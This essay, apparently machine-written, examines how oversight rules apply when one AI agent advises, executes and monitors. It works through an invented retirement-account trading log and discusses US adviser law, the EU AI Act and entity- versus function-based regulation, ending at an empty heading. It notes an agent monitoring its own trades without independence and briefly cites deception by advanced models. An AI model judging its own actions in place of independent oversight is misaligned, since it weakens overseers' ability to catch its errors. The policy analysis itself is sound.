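# When one AI system advises, acts and monitors under different oversight rules

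## The three roles and the rules that come with them

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that takes a task in ordinary words and carries out a series of actions to complete it. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and brokers have begun to try them in trading. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) in *Regulating AI Agents*, agents differ from earlier AI tools because they pursue a goal over many steps with limited or intermittent human oversight.

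One AI system can fill three roles that law and professional practice have usually given to different people. An advisor recommends a step, and someone else decides whether to take it. An executor carries out a step that changes something in the world, such as a payment or a trade. A monitor checks what an advisor recommended or an executor did, and reports or stops what is wrong. Each role has its own oversight rules, most of them older than AI. Roles matter because, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, occupying one gives a person reasons, obligations and permissions that she would not otherwise have. That paper is about the humans who put agents to work. An AI system has no legal obligations of its own, but the organisations behind it do, and those obligations can depend on the role the system fills.

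A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system, and a deployer is one that uses it for a task. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that lawmakers can divide responsibility among human actors with clearly separate roles. They are writing about companies along the supply chain, but the rules on advice, execution and monitoring rest on the same assumption, which is harder to maintain when one agent does all three.

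### An agent with a retirement account

In this invented example, a saver holds $50,000 in a retirement account, with $35,000 in a stock fund and $15,000 in a bond fund. Both funds trade on an exchange. Her written plan calls for an even split between them. A US firm registered as both an investment adviser and a broker runs an AI agent for the account. The agent is allowed to send her recommendations, place and cancel orders for moves she has approved, and write a nightly report on whether the day's trades suited her. One day's log follows.

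| Time | Log entry | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Stocks are 70% of the account and the plan says 50%. Recommend moving $10,000 from the stock fund to the bond fund. | Advisor |
| 09:10 | Client approved the move. | None (the client's own decision) |
| 09:11 | Sold $10,000 of the stock fund. Bought $5,000 of the bond fund. Placed an order for another $5,000. | Executor |
| 09:12 | Bond fund's price has jumped 2% above the value of its holdings. | Monitor |
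| 09:12 | Cancelled the open $5,000 order. | Monitor and executor |
| 10:05 | Bought the other $5,000 of the bond fund at a normal price. | Executor |
| 21:00 | Today's trades suited the client. | Monitor |

The cancellation at 09:12 counts as both execution and monitoring. It is execution because it changed the account, leaving $5,000 in cash for most of an hour, and monitoring because it came from a check that found a fault in an order and stopped it. An examiner who treats it as execution will ask whether the client's approval allowed it, which it did, since the agent had permission to cancel. An examiner who treats it as monitoring will ask whether whoever cancelled the order was independent of whoever placed it, and here they were not.

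### What overseers ask of each role

An advisor may propose and explain, and it answers to the person who decides. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of how workers deal with AI at work, found this arrangement in clinical decision support, where the systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies and clinicians kept the final authority and accountability. The line between advising and deciding was less clear in some decision-support cases, where the organisation expected its professionals to start from the system's recommendation.

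Regulators generally want advice to be competent, loyal and open to review by the person deciding. US securities law sets out these demands in unusual detail for "investment advisers". This legal category is narrower than the role of advisor because it covers only investments, but also wider because many such firms trade for their clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) splits the duty to the client into care and loyalty. Under the duty of care, a firm advising an ordinary saver must make a reasonable inquiry into her finances, experience and goals, investigate the investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information, and reasonably believe that its advice is in her best interest, which does not always mean recommending the cheapest fund. Under the duty of loyalty,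 the firm must eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for her to give informed consent.

For the 09:02 entry, care means that the agent worked from her actual plan and that the bond fund is a sensible holding for her. Loyalty means that the firm did not set the agent to favour that fund because of the fee the firm earns on it, or at least that it told her about the fee. Review depends on what she sees on her screen, so she can check the 70% against the 50% but not a fee that nobody mentioned.

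Execution raises a different worry, because by the time anyone reviews a bad trade, the money has moved. The executor gets its freedom to act from a mandate and answers to whoever gave the mandate. This is the basic idea of agency law, the law of people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a standard summary of US law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and subject to that person's control. Its section 2.02, which the teaching site Open Casebook reproduces, extends the agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. On that reading, the new order at 10:05 is within the executor's authority, because the saver had approved a $10,000 move and half of it was still outstanding. Buying a different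 bond fund that looked better would be much harder to defend.

The Restatement's definition covers only persons, so it does not apply directly to an AI agent. Kolt (2026) still uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents: they have information their principals lack, they have discretion, and their loyalty may be in doubt. Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees US brokers, raises the problem of discretion in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Among several risks for brokers, he lists agents acting beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority".

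Overseers also want to be able to stop execution, because a mandate is little use if nobody can enforce it in time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while they happen, and watching the system continuously. It concludes that for irreversible actions, such as financial transactions, later review is not enough on its own if the risk assessment finds that irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A fund trade is partly reversible, because the saver can undo it, but only by making another trade at the new price. The paper also cites a warning that the person assigned to stop the system may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing.

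A monitor needs access to the record and, sometimes, the power to halt what it monitors. Overseers care most about its independence. FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a rule for brokerage firms, requires procedures that prohibit supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to the people they supervise, or having their pay or continued employment depend on those people. The Three Lines Model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, goes further by dividing oversight inside an organisation into three lines. People who deliver the product and manage its risks form the first line. Specialists who support and challenge them, such as compliance staff, form the second. The IIA regards these specialists as never fully independent because they still belong to management. Internal auditors form the third line. They answer to the board, have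 unrestricted access to people and data, stay out of management's decisions, and decline to vouch for any activity that they run or recently ran.

FINRA and the IIA both allow some exceptions. A brokerage too small to keep its supervisors separate may depart from FINRA's prohibitions if it documents why, and how its arrangement still provides adequate supervision. The IIA (2026) replaced its older paper on the model in July, and its new statement accepts that a head of audit may take on second-line duties if safeguards protect the audit function's independence. The IIA's newsletter, *Tone at the Top* (2026), adds that independence from management does not mean complete isolation from it. So an organisation may combine roles, but it has to justify doing so and put safeguards in place. The 21:00 entry is weak by any of these standards, because the agent that chose and placed the trades also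 judged them, and it reported to the firm whose product it is.

Finance uses "monitoring" in two senses. The SEC counts it among an investment adviser's duties. A firm that earns a continuing fee on a client's assets must keep checking whether her investments, and even her type of account, still suit her, while a firm that sells a single financial plan for a single fee probably need not. That kind of monitoring is a continuation of the advice, and an advisor can properly do it. Here, the monitor's role is to check on the advisor and the executor. The agent does the SEC's kind of monitoring when it notices at 09:02 that stocks have drifted to 70%, and it does the monitor's kind at 21:00.

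### Why one agent ends up with all three roles

The roles come together partly because of how developers build agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with two layers of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. It may also contain checkpoints where a human has to approve an action. The scaffold gives the model tools and memory. The agent runs in a loop in which the model plans, acts and observes the outcome. Planning produces the content of advice, acting is execution, and monitoring begins with observing. An agent can therefore pass through something like all three roles on every turn of the loop, whether or not anyone meant it to.

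The deployer also cannot easily list in advance which step will belong to which role. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's run as a path of separate steps that the language model picks as it goes, so two runs at the same task may differ. One of the paper's examples is a customer service agent that drafts a reply, checks it against a policy and sends it. A single model chose the draft, the check and the irreversible act of sending.

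A brokerage with an advice desk, a trading desk and a compliance department also has all three roles, but different people fill them. The compliance officer did not write the recommendation and does not have the reasoning behind it in mind. She has no login for the trading system and reports to a manager outside the trading desk. Passing a file between departments takes time and leaves a record. In the agent, the model that writes a recommendation also evaluates it later, with the original reasoning still in memory. It uses the same tools and credentials to place orders and to cancel them. The log shows it moving from advisor at 09:02 to executor at 09:11 and monitor at 09:12, all within ten minutes.

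The deployer could split the work among several instances, which are running copies of a model, each with its own instructions, memory and permissions. This would restore some of the separation between departments, but not all of it, because instances of the same model share whatever the model learned in training.

Human firms blur the roles too, and the law already deals with this through disclosure. A US firm or individual registered as both investment adviser and broker may serve the same client in both capacities, but the SEC expects full and fair disclosure of when it will act in each, and suggests telling the client at the outset how she will learn of a change. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for AI companions and assistants, sets out nearly the same principle. An agent's roles may overlap, but any change of role must be explicit, so that a scheduling assistant does not silently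 become a behavioural coach. This kind of disclosure works when changes are rare enough for a client to notice them, but it is less clear what a saver would do with a notice of every change in a log like the one above, where three fall within ten minutes.

Product labels don't reliably show which roles a system fills either. In his list of agents that brokers are starting to explore, Ruppert separates surveillance agents, which watch for market manipulation and insider trading, from trade execution agents. But he says a trade execution agent also analyses the market and generates the trading strategy, so it fills at least two roles even though its label names only one.

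### Function-based and entity-based rules

A function-based rule applies to an activity, whoever performs it. Financial regulators call such rules "activity-based". *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) defines them as rules that constrain an activity by itself, regardless of what else the firm does. An operational standard for payment services is an example if it ignores the provider's other business. The attraction is that a bank and a technology company handling the same payments face the same standard. For the retirement agent, a function-based approach would apply advice rules to the 09:02 entry and execution rules to the 09:11 entry, whether a person, a program or a department was behind them.

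An entity-based rule applies because of what kind of person or organisation is acting, and covers its activities as a whole. A classic example is a bank's minimum capital requirement, which ties the bank's own funding to the riskiness of all its lending, so no single loan can satisfy or break it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes the same approach for the companies that build the most powerful AI. The rules would apply once, for example, a company's annual spending on AI research passed a threshold, and could then cover conduct unrelated to any particular model, such as guarding against sabotage by insiders. For the retirement agent, an entity-based approach would cover the firm that deployed the agent, or the developer of the model inside it, and not just what is in the log.

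The two definitions differ slightly because Borio and colleagues classify rules by what they constrain, while Ball and Ramakrishnan classify them by what triggers them. For example, a cap on mortgage size relative to house value constrains one activity, but in practice it may bind only banks, leaving other lenders free to offer mortgages above the cap. The trigger matters most for an agent, because the first thing to establish is whether a rule applies.

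The IMF (2014) used a grid of activities against types of firm to show that each kind of trigger leaves a gap. Rules that cover only one type of firm stop covering an activity when it moves to another type, and rules that cover only one activity stop covering a firm when it switches to another activity. An agent that goes from advising to trading to reporting within an hour makes the second kind of move repeatedly.

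Which rules bind this agent at a given time depends on whether the rules follow the function or the entity. If they follow the function, the agent's obligations change with nearly every line of the log, and at 09:12 two sets of rules apply to one cancelled order. If they follow the entity, the firm's status determines the agent's obligations before the market opens, and the labels in the right-hand column matter much less. Another possibility is to require different parties to perform the roles, in which case the agent should never have had permission to write the 21:00 entry.

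US law on investment advisers already combines the first two answers. The SEC holds that an adviser's duty to the client covers the entire relationship and that no contract can waive it wholesale, but that the specific obligations depend on which functions the firm has agreed to take on. This applies to automated advisers too, so the firm owes the saver loyalty at 21:00 as well as at 09:02. Supervision rules like FINRA's, which are written for human supervisors, govern whether the agent may judge its own trades.

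## Letting the rule follow the function

Supporters of function-based rules argue that the saver's protection should not depend on whether a broker, a bank clerk or a program placed the order, because she loses the same money in each case if the sale at 09:11 was wrong for her. Equal treatment also removes the incentive for regulatory arbitrage, the tendency of business to move towards the lighter rules when two kinds of firm do the same thing under different rules. It also keeps each company's burden in proportion to what its software does. A small company whose software only drafts recommendations has to meet the rules on advice, while a company whose software also moves money has to meet the rules for that as well.

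### Where the idea comes from

The best-known theoretical basis for the approach is the economist Robert Merton's *A Functional Perspective of Financial Intermediation* (1995). It argues that the functions of a financial system, such as making payments, pooling savings and managing risk, change more slowly than the institutions that perform them and vary less between countries. Competition and innovation keep shifting functions from one kind of institution to another. For example, an investor who wants the return on a stock index can buy a mutual fund, a futures contract or a bank deposit whose interest tracks the index. Rules written for the function can cover all three products.

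This reasoning applies fairly well to AI agents. The EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats the omission as deliberate, because a law tied to particular architectures would need rewriting whenever developers changed them. Advising, executing and monitoring are much older than language models and will probably outlast them. But Merton's functions are broader than these three roles. They are services that a whole financial system provides, and each may involve advice, execution and monitoring. His argument supports writing rules for functions, but it doesn't show how finely a legislature can divide them.

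The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let US banks, securities firms and insurers belong to the same corporate group, which earlier law had restricted, so Congress had to decide who would oversee these mixed groups. Under what it called "functional regulation", the SEC oversees securities activities, the states oversee insurance, and the bank regulators oversee banking. The Federal Reserve became the umbrella supervisor of each group, with limited powers over the parts that other regulators covered.

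The Act made functional regulation official, but it kept some exceptions based on the type of firm. Securities law had previously exempted banks from the definition of "broker". The Act replaced that blanket exemption with a list of activities, including certain trust and custody work, that a bank could continue without registering as a broker. The SEC and the Federal Reserve did not adopt final rules on the list until 2007. Banks kept more of their old exemption for advice. A bank counts as an investment adviser under the federal statute only when it advises an investment company, such as a mutual fund. If a bank ran the retirement agent, the 09:02 recommendation would fall outside the federal investment adviser rules that bind the firm in the example, although banking law might impose its own duties.

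### How the EU AI Act classifies systems

The EU's AI Act is the main function-based law for AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes the law's rules as addressing "specific uses of AI". The Act bans a few uses, places its heaviest duties on uses it calls high-risk, requires some transparency for others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name, usually the developer.

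A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as much medical-device software does, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may serve a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count, such as sorting job applications or scoring a person's creditworthiness.

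The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents all count as evidence of that purpose. The Act therefore classifies the whole system by what it is for, before anyone runs it, and not by whether a particular step is advice or execution. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that human involvement does not change which use a system serves, so a system that recommends whom to hire falls under the same listed use as one that makes the choice by itself.

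The three roles matter more for the exemptions. A provider can exempt a system from a listed use if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. An advisor will rarely qualify, because the European Commission considers that a system producing a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive part in the decision, which is more than preparation. A monitor, such as a system that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading, has a better chance. But that exemption assumes that a person has already made the assessment and will properly review whatever the system flags. An agent that checks its own decisions has no human assessment to check, so the exemption does not seem to cover it. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, or if it belongs to a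 larger agentic system whose combined output materially influences a high-risk decision.

### Human oversight, and who owes it

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

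Deployers have lighter duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a deployer must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, follow the provider's instructions for monitoring, and suspend the system when certain risks arise. In their reading, however, the Act does not clearly oblige a deployer to implement the oversight measures the provider designed. This is a serious gap for agents, because the deployer usually decides which accounts and tools an agent can reach.

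A deployer becomes a provider, with a provider's full duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a company licenses a general office agent and sets it to rank job applicants. Even if the software is unchanged, the company has changed the agent's purpose to a listed one and now has the same duties as the provider of a recruitment system.

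The rule makes sense because it gives the duties to whoever chose the risky function. Whether the company can meet them depends on what it can learn about the agent. A 2026 amendment, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and to give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A company that ignores such a warning could have to meet all the duties with little of this information.

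None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The member states' governments gave the law final approval on 29 June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month.

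The guidelines are unfinished too. The Commission published the draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026 and set a 23 July deadline for comments, with formal adoption to follow. Even the final version will not bind the courts. There is no enforcement record to show how well the Act's classification works for agents, so arguments about it rest on the Act's text and the draft guidance.

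### One agent, several regimes

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026) sorts agents into nine types and lists the laws each type can trigger. Most of the nine are language models that can call tools, but their legal position depends on the field they work in, what they do outside the model and whose rights they affect. The paper contrasts an agent that screens job applications, which faces all the high-risk duties, with one that summarises meeting notes, which faces only transparency duties under the Act. Four of the nine types are shown below in simplified form.

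| Type of agent | Some of its actions | Rules it can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments, detects anomalies | Data protection law; high-risk duties if it assesses creditworthiness; MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, if it gives investment advice |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks applicants, drafts rejections | High-risk duties; data protection law, including its limits on automated decisions |
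| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | Disclosure that it is an AI; data protection law; high-risk duties if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts and patches systems | Cybersecurity laws, depending on the product and the organisation; high-risk duties if it runs critical infrastructure |

The finance agent's duties depend on two conditions that can change in the middle of a conversation. If a shop owner uses one to pay her suppliers, it handles personal data from the start, so data protection law applies. If she later asks where to put some spare cash and the agent recommends a particular bond fund, that may well be investment advice, even though nobody has changed the software. Supporters of function-based rules would count this as a success, because the protection begins with the act that makes it necessary. But the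 protection depends on somebody noticing the act.

The paper therefore tells providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. It also proposes classifying actions while the agent runs. Each action would belong to a type of decision, each type of decision to a business process, and each process to a field, and the action would inherit the legal labels of everything above it. Software would combine those labels with live information, such as the model's confidence, to determine how much human oversight the action needs. Looking up the rules for each action separately is about as far as function-based regulation can go. The paper acknowledges that no existing system for controlling agents as they run can set oversight this way.

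### Objections and replies

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Act's approach suits agents at all. They argue that, besides the separate roles mentioned earlier, it assumes that systems have clear boundaries and that their risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent's boundaries are unclear because much of what it can do comes from tools that other companies run, and those companies may be neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. Its risks change when a deployer connects a new tool or gives it a new task. Knowledge about the agent is also scattered, since the model's developer cannot foresee every deployment and the deployer has limited insight into how the model works.

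Their opening example shows how much the setting can matter. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first attempt lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system, performing the same function, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters and gave away a PlayStation. This is one case with trivial stakes, but it counts against the idea that the same function always carries the same risk.

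They also cite a study by the AppliedAI Initiative, which tried to classify 106 uses of AI and had no firm answer for nearly 40% of them. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final and three years before the draft guidelines, so the share may be lower now. But some of the difficulty will remain. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that analyses leases. This is ordinary office work, but if a lease ends up in court, the agent is arguably evaluating evidence.

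A defender of the Act can reply that a provider can draw the boundaries itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent may choose among tools and learn within a session without becoming a different system in law, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. It concludes that an agent that drifts beyond this in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On this view, the Act handles unbounded agents by keeping them out of high-risk uses. That answers the objection in principle, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as traceable, and it does nothing about agents outside the high-risk list.

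Lawmakers could avoid classifying functions by placing duties on the developer, as recent laws in California and New York do, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that those laws may not cover capable agents from smaller firms.

A function-based rule also gives firms a reason to call a function something else. Under the AI Act, the provider both describes its system's intended purpose and classifies the system, so a company might market a hiring agent as an office assistant. The European Commission's draft guidelines rule out the most obvious versions of this. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough when the provider's examples promote such uses. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification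 by adding a person to approve the output.

One remaining gap is in Annex III, which exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring. The draft keeps that exemption even where the system's output may be used in a credit assessment, as long as its main purpose is detecting fraud. A separate fraud monitor can therefore avoid the duties that apply to a credit scorer, even though its warning may contribute to the refusal of the same loan.

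A regulator who reads the documents can at least see relabelling. Risks that arise only because one agent combines several functions are harder to see. Suppose that the saver changed her plan last spring to allow 70% in stocks, but the agent's memory still holds the old plan. An examiner who checks each act against the agent's own records will find that the recommendation at 09:02 was sound, the orders matched what she approved, and the report at 21:00 was correct that the trades fit the plan. If three separate departments had done this work, someone might have opened her actual file and seen the new plan.

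The draft guidelines partly meet this need. The European Commission will classify AI components that together influence a decision about a person as one system, explicitly including agents that work through linked actions. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls this "a particularly helpful signal" given the spread of agentic systems. Classifying the components together prevents a provider from splitting a hiring agent into five harmless-looking modules. But the combined system counts as high-risk only if its parts together serve a listed use. Acting as advisor, executor and monitor does not in itself make a system high-risk, and the classification does not require anyone else to do the monitoring.

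Congress addressed a similar problem in 1999 by placing the Federal Reserve above the functional regulators, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act removed several limits on the Federal Reserve's powers in that role. Both steps added supervision of the whole financial group to a system that divided oversight by function. A legislature could instead define monitoring as independent, so that a check counts only if someone other than the agent being checked performs it. The rule would still be based on function, but no single agent could comply with it while advising, acting and monitoring.

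### The retirement agent, act by act

If the saver lived in the EU, the AI Act would probably impose few requirements on her agent. The draft guidelines do not treat buying stocks and securities as an essential service. They do bring personal pension products under the Annex III entry on life and health insurance, but that entry covers systems that assess a person's insurance risk or set a price, and this agent does neither. The agent would then fall outside the high-risk class, and Article 14's duty of human oversight would not apply, even though it trades with her retirement savings. Under the Act she would mainly have a right to know that she was dealing with an AI. How well a function-based law protects her therefore depends on whether the legislature listed the function. Stronger protection would come from MiFID II, which has separate rules for giving advice and for executing orders,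 and from DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which could cover the agent's developer as a technology supplier.

US rules are straightforward to apply to most of the log. The advice at 09:02 must meet the duties of care and loyalty. The orders at 09:11 and 10:05 must stay within her approval, and a broker must also use reasonable diligence to get her a favourable price. Waiting for the bond fund to return to a normal price fits that duty well. The same rules would apply if a person had placed the orders, as the approach intends.

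The cancellation at 09:12 is harder because the rules for its two functions conflict. The execution rules favour speed. Had the open order gone through at a price 2% too high, she would have overpaid by about $100 on $5,000. The monitoring rules favour an independent check, but the order might have gone through before a compliance officer had read the alert. Applying both sets of rules does not settle which should take priority. A sensible regulator might let an agent stop its own order without asking anyone, since a cancelled purchase is usually easy to place again, and require the independent check only for orders that go ahead. Someone would have to write that rule specifically for the combination of the two functions.

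The result at 21:00 depends on what the firm calls the report. If the firm calls it a supervisory review, the obvious standard is the ban on supervising one's own activities, and the agent fails it. If the firm calls it a message to the client, the firm mainly has to make it fair and not misleading. The saver reads the same sentence in both cases. A regulator focused on function would ignore the title, ask who else at the firm looked at the day's trades, and treat the report as the supervision if nobody did.

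## Letting the rule follow the entity

Supporters of entity-based rules argue mainly from cases like the saver's out-of-date plan, where one fault spoils the agent's work in all three roles. They say regulators should supervise the firm as a whole because much of its risk comes from the way its activities combine. It is also easier to find a firm than to classify an act. A firm has an address, owners and money to pay a penalty, whichever role its software was filling at the time.

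### The argument from banking

The argument is most developed in finance. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and uses the money for loans that borrowers repay over years. The danger of a run comes from doing both. A company that lent only its shareholders' money could wait for repayment, and one that kept every deposit in cash could always return it. Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, conclude that combinations like this make entity-based measures central to financial stability rules. They would use an activity-based rule when the trouble starts in the activity and a regulator can limit it without considering the rest of the firm. They prefer an entity-based rule when the firm's failure would cause its activities to fail too.

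In *Regulating fintech*, a speech to a European Parliament working group, Restoy (2021) makes the same point about lenders. Two companies can make identical loans and still pose different risks if one lends its own money and the other lends its depositors'. Restoy, who then chaired the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, would limit entity-based rules to areas such as financial stability and competition. In consumer protection and preventing money laundering, he sees no policy reason to treat providers of the same service differently.

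That division makes it harder to apply the banking argument to the retirement agent, because the saver's complaint would be about consumer protection. On Restoy's view, rules on advice and rules on trading should be enough for her. Supporters of an entity-based rule have to show that combining the roles creates a risk of its own, such as the out-of-date plan. Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Big tech regulation*, describe something similar in large technology groups, whose subsidiaries often depend on the same data and technical facilities, much as the agent's three roles share a model and a memory.

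A bad rebalancing hurts one saver, so it does less damage than a bank run, which can spread through an economy. But if the firm runs the same agent for 100,000 savers, a flaw in how the agent updates its memory could affect all their accounts on the same morning. An examiner who looked at one account's trades couldn't see that.

### Equal treatment and its limits

Borio and colleagues dispute supporters' claim that function-based rules treat competitors equally, at least where the aim is to protect the financial system. Suppose one company handles most of a country's card payments and another handles very few. An outage at the large company would do far more damage, so a regulator has good reason to hold it to a stricter operating standard. The rule would still be activity-based, since it would concern only payments, but it would put the larger company at a disadvantage. The popular slogan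 "same activity, same risk, same regulation" obscures this because "risk" could mean the failure of a firm, of one activity or of several.

Their finding gives a regulator grounds to demand more resilience from an AI agent that trades for a million accounts than from one that trades for fifty, but it doesn't justify letting the smaller firm's agent recommend unsuitable funds.

Borio and colleagues also argue for using both kinds of rule together, which they call a "belt-and-braces approach". A cap on mortgage size limits the risk of each loan, and a capital requirement cushions the bank against losses on all of them, so each rule covers some of what the other misses. Regulators often combine the two without saying so. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, described its policy on investment funds as activity-based, but Borio and colleagues point out that important parts of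 fund regulation, such as liquidity and leverage requirements, apply to a fund's whole balance sheet.

Entity-based rules also have a well-known weakness. Money and Banking (2017), an economics blog, argued that higher capital requirements for banks based solely on their size may just move the risk to other firms. This is a serious objection, but activity-based rules can be avoided too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Complementary Macroprudential Regulation of Nonbank Entities and Activities* notes that in practice such rules rarely apply uniformly to all financial firms, particularly in the United States, and that firms exploit the gaps.

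After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act let a new council of regulators place a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress would threaten financial stability, and also let the council recommend tighter rules for a risky activity, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Case Against Activity-Based Financial Regulation* (2017). In 2017 the US Treasury proposed concentrating on activities. The blog post opposed the change and called it a sharp departure from how regulators had treated systemic risk since the crisis.

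### Three options for technology companies

Large technology companies that offer payments and loans raise a similar question to AI agents, because they also combine functions that used to belong to separate firms. Restoy argues that they need more entity-based rules. Most already hold licences for the financial services they sell, so activity-based rules on consumer protection already apply. In his view, the gaps concern risks from the group as a whole, such as the effect on banks if a company that supplies their cloud computing failed.

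In *Big techs in finance*, Carstens (2023), then head of the BIS, set out three options for regulating big tech companies that offer financial services. Under "restriction", the law would bar these companies from regulated financial activities. Under "segregation", a company would have to put its financial business into a separate subgroup, with barriers between it and the rest of the company. Under "inclusion", the company could keep its businesses together, but the whole group would have to meet requirements on governance, conduct, operational resilience and, where appropriate, financial soundness. Carstens thought that combining segregation and inclusion might be desirable. Ehrentraud and colleagues, who worked out both in detail, call segregation simpler and bolder, and inclusion better tailored to the specific risks. Their version of segregation also covers what the financial subgroup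 still shares with the rest of the company, such as data and technical infrastructure.

All three options have a counterpart for agents. A regulator could forbid agents to place orders in retirement accounts. It could require segregation, where the firm runs the trading part separately and limits what it shares with the rest. Or it could choose inclusion and let one agent fill all three roles, provided the firm shows how it governs the whole arrangement. Inclusion is the purest form of letting the rule follow the entity. Segregation is harder for an agent than for a company, because a company usually already has subsidiaries with their own staff and accounts, while an agent has one memory that everything passes through.

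### Why Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan defend entity-based rules for frontier AI companies by comparing banks with drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions don't usually make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators have to watch the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous monitoring and the processes around the model.

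They consider two other triggers and find both inadequate. One is a property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Part of its strength came from computation it used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

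Training computation is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it includes generating artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. Companies would have an incentive to choose the definition that kept their models just under the threshold. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the need to count computation but create a worse incentive, since a developer could escape regulation by not looking for those capabilities.

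Another objection, which applies directly to agents, is that a system may consist of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel, none of which crosses the threshold. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. In the paper's example, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has some. A rule that assesses the models separately could miss the danger of connecting them.

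The other trigger is how an AI system is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees it. They also doubt that users could deal with faults that arise in training. It makes little sense to give users the duty of guarding against an AI system that might defraud them.

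One sample trigger would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators would then not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A covered company might instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and report big decisions in between.

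They concede that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold, but answer that courts and regulators already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. They admit they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to models well behind the frontier, although they think the largest developers would still need separate rules.

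The argument is persuasive for the risks it addresses, which include deception by advanced models and help with biological weapons. It is much less persuasive for the retirement agent. The brokerage that deployed the agent almost certainly doesn't spend $1 billion a year on AI research. The rule would instead reach the developer of the underlying model, a company that has never seen the saver's plan.

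### The thresholds in California and New York

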